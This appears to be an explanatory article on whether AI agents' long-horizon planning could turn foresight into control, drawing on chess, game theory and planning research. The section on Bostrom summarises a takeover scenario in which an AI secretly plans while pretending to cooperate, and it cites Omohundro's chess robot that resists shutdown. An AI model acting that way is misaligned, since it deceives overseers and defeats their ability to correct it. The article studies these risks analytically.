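# Long-horizon strategic planning by AI agents: how foresight could turn into control of outcomes

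## What planning ahead is, and how it could bring control

Long-horizon strategic planning means choosing actions now for their consequences many steps later, while other agents are also making choices. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a chess program or an AI system that operates a computer. Game theorists, psychologists and AI researchers have studied this kind of planning, very often in board games, which have exact rules and clear results. It matters to AI safety because a system that sees further ahead than the people around it, and predicts what they will do, might steer events toward its goals even if it starts with little money, authority or equipment.

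### A rook given up on move 24

On January 20, 1999, in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee, Garry Kasparov played White against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. On move 24, Kasparov took a pawn with his rook, and Topalov captured the rook. Two moves later Topalov took a knight as well. Kasparov had given up a rook and a knight for two pawns, a deficit that normally loses the game. But in return he had an attack that drove the black king all the way to White's back rank, and he won the queen on move 38 and a rook on move 39. Topalov resigned after move 44.

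The *state* is the arrangement of the pieces and whose turn it is. A move is an *action*, and the opponent's answer is a *reply*. *Look-ahead* means working out future actions and replies before choosing the present action. Chess programmers measure it in plies. A ply is one move by one side, and a program's *search depth* is the number of plies it explores ahead of the current position. Thirty plies separate the rook sacrifice from the capture on move 39.

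Nobody can examine every continuation of an ordinary chess position for 30 plies (15 moves by each side). If each side had three reasonable moves at every turn, there would be 3^30 continuations, or about 200 trillion. Kasparov's idea was a combination, a sequence of threats that leaves the opponent very few answers. If Black has only one playable reply each time and White still has three moves to consider, there are 3^15 continuations, or about 14 million, and an expert can discard most of them without calculating them. The difficulty of foreseeing a plan therefore depends as much on the number of plausible alternatives along the way as on the plan's length.

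Kasparov later wrote that he had visualised the winning position fifteen moves ahead. In the chess.com article *25 Years Ago, Kasparov-Topalov Was Played In Wijk Aan Zee*, Topalov said that the line became forced at some point, but that he did not think Kasparov had seen the final position. Either way, Kasparov's calculation had gaps, and his plan worked in part because Topalov chose replies that suited it. Topalov would have done better to decline the rook by moving his king, but he said he accepted it because he found the sacrifice "very interesting". On move 31 he could have given a rook check. Kasparov had considered that check during play and judged that it led to a better endgame for White, and he realised only afterwards that Black could have fought for a draw there.

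A player who cannot calculate to the end of the game must judge the position where the calculation stops. A *value function* is an estimate of how good a position is, used in place of searching further. The beginner's version adds up material, counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. By that count, Kasparov was six points behind after Black's 26th move. A better value function would also account for the exposed black king, and a player using it might choose the sacrifice after looking only a few moves ahead. Search depth therefore differs from *planning horizon*, which is how far into the future an agent weighs consequences. A good value function can extend the planning horizon well past the last position the agent examined.

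Agents may also care less about a reward the later it comes. The usual way to express this is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The total value of a course of action is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Take a simplified sacrifice that costs five points now and returns nine points fifteen moves later. Its value is −5 + 9γ¹⁵. With γ at 0.99 that comes to about +2.7, and the agent makes the sacrifice. With γ at 0.95 it comes to about −0.8, and the agent declines. The break-even point is near 0.96, so a small change in patience reverses the decision. An agent whose planning horizon stops at ten moves declines whatever its discount factor, because the nine points never enter its sum. Researchers call an agent *myopic* if it weighs only immediate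 or near-term consequences.

All these sums depend on the agent's picture of the world. *Model error* is the gap between what that picture predicts and what happens. A chess player knows exactly what each move does to the board, so errors come from guessing wrongly about the opponent, overlooking a reply, or misjudging the last position considered. Outside games, an agent is also often wrong about what its own actions will do.

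To say how much better one player is than another, chess organisations use the *Elo rating*, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives an expected score. If a player is rated d points above the opponent, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Lichess' *Kasparov's Immortal game* lists Kasparov at 2812 and Topalov at 2700. The 112-point gap gives Kasparov an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.28)), or about 0.66 per game. Over a hundred games, that could mean 66 wins and 34 losses, or 32 wins and 68 draws. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Ratings compare only players in the same pool, and they are based on results, so they don't show why a player wins. A higher-rated player may look further ahead, judge positions better, or know more openings.

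### Four links from foresight to control

In chess, the way from seeing further to deciding the outcome is short. The wider claim about AI agents needs a longer argument, and it helps to set that argument out as a chain of four links:

1. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions further ahead than others do.
2. It predicts how others will respond.
3. It turns these predictions into resources and position that accumulate, so that one gain makes the next easier.
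4. Neither chance nor opposition washes the gains out.

A manufacturer might foresee a component shortage two years ahead. Expecting its competitors to notice only when prices rise, it signs long supply contracts while they are still cheap. When the shortage comes, it has goods to sell and its competitors do not, and it uses the profit to try to buy a supplier. So far, foresight has led to early action, an advantage over competitors, and more money to invest. But a new design could then make the component unnecessary, a regulator could block the purchase, or the competitors could jointly build a factory. In any of these cases, the manufacturer would have profited from its foresight without gaining lasting control of the market.

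Kasparov faced none of those hazards, because chess involves no dice, a captured queen stays captured, and Topalov could not bring in allies or change the rules when he began to lose. Whether gains last outside such protected conditions is the most disputed part of the chain. Barak and Edelman base their scepticism on it in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, because they think real life is too chaotic to reward very elaborate strategies.

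Different kinds of evidence bear on different links between foresight and control. Mathematicians can prove how far ahead a plan stays useful, or what a player gains by foreseeing a rival's reply, but only under stated assumptions, and a proof cannot establish that the world meets them. Matches between chess programs measure how much deeper search helps against a live opponent. When the stronger side starts with fewer pieces, a match also tests whether good play can build up an advantage from a poor position, though chess involves no luck and no third parties. Research on the inner computations of trained networks, and on how human experts think, addresses only prediction, meaning whether the networks and experts look ahead and how far.

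Trials of language-model agents come closer to the case that worries people. They can show whether such agents stick to a plan and whether they anticipate a rival. But most take place in simulated businesses or games, where the agents face only the opposition that the designers built in. Data on human forecasters and leaders come from the real world, with its accidents and resistance, so they are the best available guide to whether gains last. But the people in these data differ from one another far less than a very capable AI system might differ from a person.

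The claim fails if any one link fails, so moderate confidence in each link gives low confidence in the whole. If four links were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent, because an agent that predicts replies well should also be better at surviving opposition, which raises the figure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats a broader argument similarly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave rough probabilities to six premises leading to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070 and arrived at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He describes these numbers as subjective and highly unstable.

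### Bostrom's "strategizing"

The best-known statement of the claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, the system would need strategizing to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), a paper on software requirements, includes forecasting in its paraphrase of this ability. Strategizing therefore covers predicting consequences, predicting how others will respond, and some of the work of making gains last.

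Strategizing accounts for only part of how an AI system would accumulate resources. In Bostrom's list, the money, hardware and supporters come largely from the other superpowers: hacking to steal computers and funds, economic productivity to earn money, and social manipulation to win people over. Strategizing determines the order in which to use them. In the takeover scenario that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, an AI system first becomes good at improving itself, then secretly works out a robust long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and only afterwards acts in the open. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilisation, so a system that merely planned better than any single general or chief executive would not qualify.

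In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off.

Bostrom begins his chapter with humans' dominance over other animals, which he attributes to a slightly expanded set of mental faculties. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously, but concedes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice despite being much more intelligent. He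 adds that culture and technology may explain human control better than intelligence does. The animal comparison supports the idea that minds can bring control over an environment. But it is poor evidence about planning in particular, because humans gained language, teaching and large-scale cooperation along with foresight, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, similarly objects to treating intelligence as one quantity. It argues that how fast a system can improve depends on how strongly each kind of task resists improvement. If so, rapid progress in hacking or technology design does not guarantee equal progress in strategy, where an agent may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

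A later essay, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, narrows the concern to what it calls strategically superhuman agents, AI systems that are better than the most capable human groups at acting strategically in the real world. The skills it lists closely match the first three links: modelling the world and above all people, persuading people and forming coalitions with them, and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events. One reader objected that a clever agent on a laptop with little money would achieve little, particularly against humans who have AI tools. The reply was that the definition is about what an agent can do in its actual situation, so an agent counts only if it already has the means to rival those groups.

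That answer meets the objection, but if the definition includes the means, it is hardly surprising that such an agent would be powerful. The harder question is whether an agent with only the skill can acquire the means, and the argument relies on the accumulation link to show that it can.

### Planning ability, distant goals and long tasks

People often use "long-horizon" to mean three separate things: that an agent can *plan far ahead*, that it has *goals about the distant future*, or that it can *work on a task for a long time* without losing track of it.

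Being able to plan, having distant goals and running for a long time are different things. A chess engine can plan dozens of turns ahead, but its goals end with the game, so it has no use for money or allies next year. Someone who buys lottery tickets in the hope of a comfortable old age has a distant goal but no real plan. A program that checks a million files for errors, one after another, may run for a week without needing to plan beyond the current file.

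Carlsmith's definitions help separate ability from motive. A system does *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A system could meet both conditions and still have only short-term goals, such as finishing an afternoon's work. The four links concern what an agent can do, but whether it would try depends on its goals, which designers may be able to influence separately.

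Measurements of task length are especially easy to mistake for measurements of how far ahead a model plans. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a *task time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model might finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, and the figure does not measure how far ahead the model looked when making a decision. Translating a long manual page by page could take a skilled translator weeks, though hardly any choice on page 3 depends on foreseeing page 300. Negotiating a ceasefire might take only an afternoon but depend on what each side expects the other to do over the following year.

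## Theory: how many steps ahead a plan stays useful

How far ahead an agent can usefully plan depends on how many possible futures it must consider, how often a step of its plan goes wrong, and how fast small errors in its picture of the world grow. A short formula describes each of these limits.

### The number of possible futures

If every position offers b moves, a program that looks d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, must examine about b^d positions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side therefore gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine examining a million variations per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

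Faster computers help less than one might expect. A program that can examine N positions reaches a depth of

d = ln N / ln b

so 1,000 times more computation adds ln 1000 / ln b plies. With 35 moves per position, that is 6.91 / 3.56, or about 2 plies: one extra move by each side.

Programs can do better by *pruning*, which means skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets Black win a queen. It doesn't need to examine Black's other replies to the second move. If the program always looked at the best moves first, it would examine only about b^(d/2) positions, and the same thousandfold increase would add about 4 plies. Real programs have to guess which moves are best, so they gain less from this kind of pruning. They can search deeper by also discarding moves that merely look bad, but they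 risk missing a sacrifice like Kasparov's.

Shannon got around the problem by stopping the search early and scoring the positions it had reached with a value function. His example function gives the usual points for material, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The program scores the positions where its search stops, then works backward on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In Shannon's smallest illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Shannon warned that such a formula only makes sense in quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side appears to be a queen ahead.

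*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a small test, in a simulated control task, of using a value function in place of longer look-ahead. The planner added the rewards of its next few steps to a learned estimate of the long-term value of the situation they would lead to. Planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one, but planning nine ended up no better than five. Some problems also lose little from a short horizon. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of a problem's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from planning only a few steps ahead, even when the agent's model is accurate.

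Shannon took his value function from chess players' rules of thumb, and modern programs learn theirs from a great many games. But an agent in a situation with few precedents, such as a new kind of political crisis, has much less to learn from and may have to rely more on look-ahead.

### Errors at each step

Suppose each step of a plan succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan. If failures are independent, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability p^n, and half of all plans survive for

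n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps that half of all plans survive | Chance that a 50-step plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.5% |
| 95% | about 13 | 8% |
| 99% | about 69 | 61% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 95% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the failure rate to a fifth, so a plan can stay useful for about five times as many steps. Improving reliability therefore extends plans much more than adding computation does in a full search, where a thousandfold increase adds two plies. The formula measures length in steps rather than time, so thirteen steps could be thirteen chess moves or thirteen stages of a career that takes decades.

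Both assumptions behind the formula are often false. Agents can notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent with a 95 per cent success rate fixes nine out of ten failures, its effective success rate is 99.5 per cent, and half of its plans survive about 138 steps. Failures also tend to cluster. A company that misjudges a competitor may get five decisions wrong for the same reason, while one that judges it correctly gets all five right. When failures cluster, more plans survive than the formula predicts.

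It is also hard to know which kind of per-step accuracy to measure. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings change when an agent acts. The version that best predicted the next step was the worst of the three for long-horizon planning. Its sharper predictions may have led the planner to choose extreme actions. But the comparison covers only one task, and the versions also differed in how much past input they used, so the cause remains uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate how many steps ahead a plan will stay useful from a model's prediction error alone.

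### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially until two nearly identical situations have nothing in common. If errors double every T days, a forecast that starts with error e stays within a tolerable error E for

t = T × log₂(E / e)

days. Take a doubling time of two days as an example. Data that are 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 days. To gain another 20 days, the forecaster needs data that are 1,000 times better again. An AI system with far better instruments than anyone else would see a few weeks further into such a system, and it could not get years of warning by the same route.

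Chaos limits forecasts of particular events much more than forecasts of averages. Nobody can predict the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but it's safe to plan for July being warmer than January. Chaos therefore limits a strategist less when the plan depends only on averages than when it depends on a particular event.

### Why a poor model calls for a shorter horizon

An agent with an inaccurate model can make worse decisions if it plans as far ahead as it can, even with unlimited computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

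The analysis uses *Markov decision processes*, a standard mathematical model of decision-making. At each step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Here, the agent has to estimate these probabilities from experience. The problem sets a discount factor, γ_eval, that is used to measure the agent's actual performance. The agent plans with its own discount factor, γ, which may be smaller. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 steps when γ is 0.9.

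The *planning loss* is the value the agent gives up, in the worst starting state, by following its own plan instead of the best possible one. Jiang and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is no greater than

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest reward available in one step, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at that γ, depending on the unknown probabilities.

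The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. If γ_eval is 0.99, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the first term from 90R to zero but multiplies the second by at least 100.

The second term grows because of *overfitting*, which means treating accidents in a small sample as real patterns. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has one best policy, barring ties, regardless of its data about later states. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy can come out best under some estimate of the probabilities, so a few unlucky observations can lead the agent to a bad one.

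The formula is too loose to calculate the best horizon, so Jiang and colleagues also ran experiments. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each, set γ_eval to 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short samples of experience. The best planning discount factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps instead of 100. In almost every problem, the best discount factor rose with more data. These figures probably exaggerate how short the horizon should be elsewhere, because the effects of an early action fade quickly in a small random problem, whereas a decision to build a factory can matter for decades.

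The same pattern appeared when the agent knew the rules exactly but could not explore every possibility. Jiang and colleagues tested a search program on a simulated robot that looks for valuable rocks, allowing it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

Later work has made the horizon more flexible. *POMRL* (2022) finds that good prior knowledge lengthens the best horizon, just as more data does. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lets the planning horizon vary from state to state, so the agent looks further ahead where its model has proved accurate. These results mean that an AI system trying to out-plan people needs more than processing power. If its information is as poor as everyone else's, it may do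 better to gather more before planning further ahead.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Dana Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in infinitely many games, a program chooses worse moves when it searches deeper, though researchers had taken the opposite for granted. In these games, whenever the choice matters, m of the available moves keep a winning position and n lose it, so a player who moves at random is right with probability m/(m + n). Nau showed that, with almost any imperfect value function, a program's chance of being right approaches this same probability as it searches deeper, unless it can see the end of the game. As the program takes maximums and minimums over a growing number of unreliable estimates, all the moves come to look equally good, and it ends up picking among them at random.

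Two years later, in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player discards the left or right half, the other discards the top or bottom half, and they take turns until one square remains. The last player to move wins if that square is a one. Nau's program judged positions by counting the ones. With 15 moves left, it chose correctly 58.8 per cent of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 50.1 per cent of the time when it looked 13 moves ahead. When it looked 14 moves ahead, it made no mistakes, because it could then determine who would win.

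Nau then changed how he filled the board so that closely related positions had similar prospects, and deeper search now helped. With 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7 per cent at a depth of one to 98.1 per cent at a depth of 12. He suggested that chess and checkers are more like this second game, since a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. In chess as a whole, programs do play better when they search deeper.

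But looking further ahead can lead to worse moves even in ordinary games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) extends the result to the search method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which samples many lines of play and averages their results. The paper's proof assumes a program that explores far more indiscriminately than a sensible programmer would allow, but its experiments with artificial games also showed the effect.

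According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of the earlier work, the danger is greatest when there are many possible moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the value function can give only a few scores. A diplomat might face similar conditions if they can judge possible agreements only as "good" or "bad" and changing one clause can turn a good agreement into a bad one, or the reverse. Nobody has measured how common these conditions are in politics or business.

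### Controlling what one cannot predict

Even if life is too chaotic to reward elaborate strategies, as Barak and Edelman argue, an agent can sometimes control a system it cannot predict. Someone balancing a broom on their palm does not know which way it will lean a minute from now, but they keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand.

Regular correction makes a large difference in the chaos example. If a deviation doubles every two days and nobody intervenes, it grows about a millionfold in 40 days. If an agent instead measures the deviation every two days and corrects all of it except the measurement error, the deviation never exceeds twice that error, however long the agent continues. The agent therefore needs to forecast only two days ahead, even if the plan runs for 40.

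Engineers use the same principle when they let a program plan a few steps, take only the first, observe the result and plan again. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that such a planner never needs an accurate 20-step prediction, because each new observation corrects its picture of the world. In tests on four simulated control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. When the planner planned 20 steps ahead with the same model, its results on three of the tasks were 9 to 86 per cent worse than at its standard horizon of 6 steps.

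In chaotic systems, small corrections can be remarkably powerful. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, started from the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many regular cycles. The system never settles into any of them, because they are unstable, but it keeps passing close by. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the system's behaviour and use the record to locate some of these cycles.
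2. Choose the cycle that gives the best results.
3. Wait until the system wanders near it.
4. Adjust a control slightly on each pass, so that the system stays there.

The simplest version of the last step has only one dimension. Suppose the system is a distance x from the desired point, and this distance is multiplied by λ on each pass. Adjusting the control by p moves the unstable point by gp. The adjustment that brings the system back to the desired point on the next pass is

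p = λx / ((λ − 1)g)

If the distance is 0.01, λ is 2 and g is 1, then p is 0.02. This moves the unstable point 0.02 in the direction of the deviation, leaving the system 0.01 short of it. On the next pass that gap doubles to 0.02, which puts the system exactly at the unstable point's original position. A tiny adjustment is enough because the instability that makes long forecasts impossible also amplifies the adjustment's effect.

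However, the controller needs a part of the system it can adjust, frequent measurements, and a record long enough to show how the system behaves near the chosen cycle, although it doesn't need the underlying equations. It also has to wait for the system to come close to that cycle, and halving the largest permitted adjustment more than doubles the average wait. Random disturbances must be small compared with the adjustments. When Ott and colleagues added noise to a simulated system, it usually stayed near the target but occasionally broke away, and the controller had to wait again. Most importantly, the controller can only stabilise a cycle that the system already contains.

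These results weaken the objection from chaos but do not remove it. Replanning works if the agent can notice a mistake and correct it before the mistake does serious harm, so it is much less useful for actions that cannot be undone. Kasparov could revise his later moves against Topalov, but he could not take back the rook, so he had to judge reasonably well where the sacrifice would lead. A company signing a ten-year contract or a government starting a war needs the same kind of foresight.

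### What the models leave out

None of these results accounts for a rival. The formulas for reliability and chaos contain no other agents, the probabilities in Jiang and colleagues' proof stay fixed whatever the agent intends, and the system in Ott and colleagues' method does not counteract the controller. A rival who can adjust the same control and wants the system elsewhere could cancel the controller's adjustments. If the controller adjusts the control by 0.02 and the rival adjusts it by −0.02, the distance from the target doubles as if neither had acted.

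Game trees include an opponent, but a very restricted one. Shannon's program models Black as a player who sees the same position as White, wants exactly the opposite, and judges the outcome by White's value function. People in business and politics keep secrets, misjudge their interests, form alliances and change the rules. They also learn, so a plan that exploits a competitor's habits may stop working once the competitor notices, and the planner's data on those habits will then be out of date.

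Other planners can also make the future easier to foresee. Governments publish timetables, companies sign contracts, and a player with only one good reply will probably find it. So whether other planners shorten or lengthen the useful horizon depends on what they want, what they know and how many choices they have.

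## Theory: what a player gains by seeing further than others

A rival's reaction can ruin a plan, but a planner who foresees the reaction can use it. How much the planner gains depends on how far ahead the rival looks and on whether one side's gain must be the other's loss.

### Two firms in one market

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If A produces x and B produces y, A earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest when x = (12 − y)/2. B's best reply to A has the same form. When the firms choose at the same time, their outputs are best replies to each other only if both produce 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

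If A chooses first and B sees that choice, A can foresee that B will respond to an output of x with (12 − x)/2. A's profit will then be x(12 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 6. B responds with 3, the price falls to 3, and A earns 18 while B earns 9. Economists call A the *Stackelberg leader*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published the model in 1934. The formulas in *Algorithmic game theory* (2025), a set of lecture slides, imply that the leader produces twice as much as the follower in a market of any size if both firms have the same constant cost per unit.

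To earn the extra 2, A needs *commitment* as well as foresight. B has to see the output of 6 and believe that A will not go back on it. Without commitment, once B has settled on 3, A would do better to cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. If B expected that cut, it would produce 3.75 instead of 3, A would adjust again, and the firms would work their way back to 4 each.

B can look ahead too. Suppose the firms set their outputs every month, and B keeps producing 4 whatever A does. While A stays at 6, the price is 2, so A earns 12 and B earns 8. B earns 1 a month less than if it gave way, but A earns 4 less than before it tried to lead. If A concludes that B will never give way, A's best output is 4, and both firms go back to earning 16. Over 100 months, B profits from refusing if A gives in within 87 months, whereas A profits from holding out only if B gives way within 33. A myopic B would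 give way at once, because that earns it 9 this month instead of 8.

The refusal doesn't always work. If A really cannot reduce its output, B only hurts itself by resisting. And if both firms know which month is the last, B has no reason to resist in that month, so A can safely produce 6. Resisting in the month before therefore has no influence on A either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Game theorists call a similar result the *chain-store paradox*. It is puzzling because real companies often do fight early rivals to deter later ones.

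In some markets, a firm earns more by following than by leading. Suppose the firms set prices instead of outputs, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one leads, it charges about 4.29 and earns 32.1, while the follower charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that in a broad class of games between two identical firms, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both chose at the same time. Two far-sighted firms may therefore both try to move first in some games and both wait in others.

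Under fairly general conditions, commitment still helps the player who makes it, or at least does no harm. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) found that in two-player games where the leader can commit to choosing at random with fixed probabilities, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as without commitment. But the more far-sighted player doesn't necessarily get to lead. *Endogenous Stackelberg leadership* (1999) finds that in a market like the first one, when either firm may commit early, the firm with lower costs should emerge as leader because committing is riskier for the higher-cost firm.

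### One move ahead or many

Jehiel (1995), in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games*, studied players who forecast only a limited number of moves ahead. Two players take turns forever, choosing from finite lists of actions. Player 1 forecasts the next n₁ moves and player 2 the next n₂, and each picks the action with the best average payoff over that period. In equilibrium all their forecasts are correct, including forecasts of what would follow actions they reject. Jehiel proved that such an equilibrium always exists, that it is cyclical, and that the players' memory does not affect the set of equilibria.

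Correct forecasts are a strong assumption. *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) showed that players can learn to make them during the game by comparing a finite set of forecasting rules with what happens. The proof requires that each player's set contains all sufficiently short repeating patterns and that players make rare random mistakes.

The two firms show what different amounts of foresight are worth. Let them take turns setting an output that lasts for two months, and let them choose any output instead of one from a finite list. A firm that looks no moves ahead considers only the current month, while a firm that looks one move ahead also considers the month after its rival's reply. Neither discounts later profits. Their outputs then settle at these levels:

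| A looks ahead | B looks ahead | Outputs of A and B | Monthly profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no moves | no moves | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| one move | no moves | 4.8 and 3.6 | 17.3 and 13.0 |
| without limit | no moves | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| one move | one move | 4.2 and 4.2 | 15.1 and 15.1 |

Against a myopic rival, A gets almost two thirds of its maximum possible gain by looking just one move ahead. When both firms look one move ahead, each produces a little more in the hope that the other will cut back, and both earn less than two myopic firms would. In this market, foresight is profitable only for a firm that looks further ahead than its rival. In other games, Jehiel (2001) found in *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* that limited foresight can sometimes lead players to cooperate even though each is tempted to betray the other.

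A planner may also be wrong about how far its rival sees. *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who have different amounts of foresight and are unsure how much their opponents have. If A tries to lead, it gains 2 a month if B gives way but loses 4 if B refuses. For a single month, A should therefore try to lead only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to give way.

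Beyond a certain point, additional foresight cannot change the present decision. Garcia (2004) proved that in games with discounting and limited rewards, the players' first equilibrium moves do not depend on events beyond a certain *forecast horizon*. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, rewards after the hundredth step make up at most 0.6 per cent of the largest possible total.

### Exploiting a rival who learns from the past

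Many people and programs choose mainly by what has worked so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much a planner, called the optimizer, can earn against such a rival in a game repeated many times.

The learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by repeating its best single action throughout, against the same moves by the optimizer. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. The *Stackelberg value* is the most the optimizer could earn in one round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, if the learner then gives its best reply. Firm A's Stackelberg value is 18.

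Deng and colleagues proved that, against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round if the game lasts long enough. The optimizer must know the learner's payoffs, which must stay the same, but it doesn't need to know the learning method. The result also requires that the learner have no action that some mixture of its other actions always equals or beats.

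Some optimizers can do even better against a *mean-based* learner, one that nearly always plays whichever action has the best total payoff so far. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the optimizer chooses between Top and Bottom, and the learner between Left, Mid and Right. Each cell below gives the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
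| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. To earn more, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second:

1. During the first half, Left has the best total, so the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns about 0 per round. Mid loses 1 every round and falls far behind.
2. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose 1 per round, and its total soon drops below zero.
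3. Right, with a total of exactly zero, now has the best record. The learner plays it, and the optimizer earns 2 per round.
4. Mid would now bring the learner 1 per round, but it needs the whole second half to make up its earlier losses.

Over a long game, the optimizer averages about 1 per round. It makes no profit for half the game so that the learner gets a misleading record, a plan a myopic player would never choose. Yet the learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it much more over the whole game.

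The learner could have protected itself without looking ahead, by keeping its *swap regret* low. This measure also counts what the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used it, such as playing Mid whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret, and they point out that a known method converts any no-regret algorithm into one that keeps swap regret low. The same limit applies if the learner has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

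An optimizer may be unable to find the best plan even if it knows exactly how its rival learns. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every efficient algorithm falls short of the best plan by more than a certain fixed amount per round in some games. Their proof covers a wide range of mean-based learners and uses games in which the number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. It concerns the hardest games, so it doesn't show how often a good plan is easy to find, as it was in the example with Top and Bottom.

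The guarantee also weakens with more players. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the optimizer earns less than the Stackelberg value. The optimizer can still secure a different value, defined by assuming that the learners coordinate their replies. Predicting each rival separately is therefore no longer enough.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

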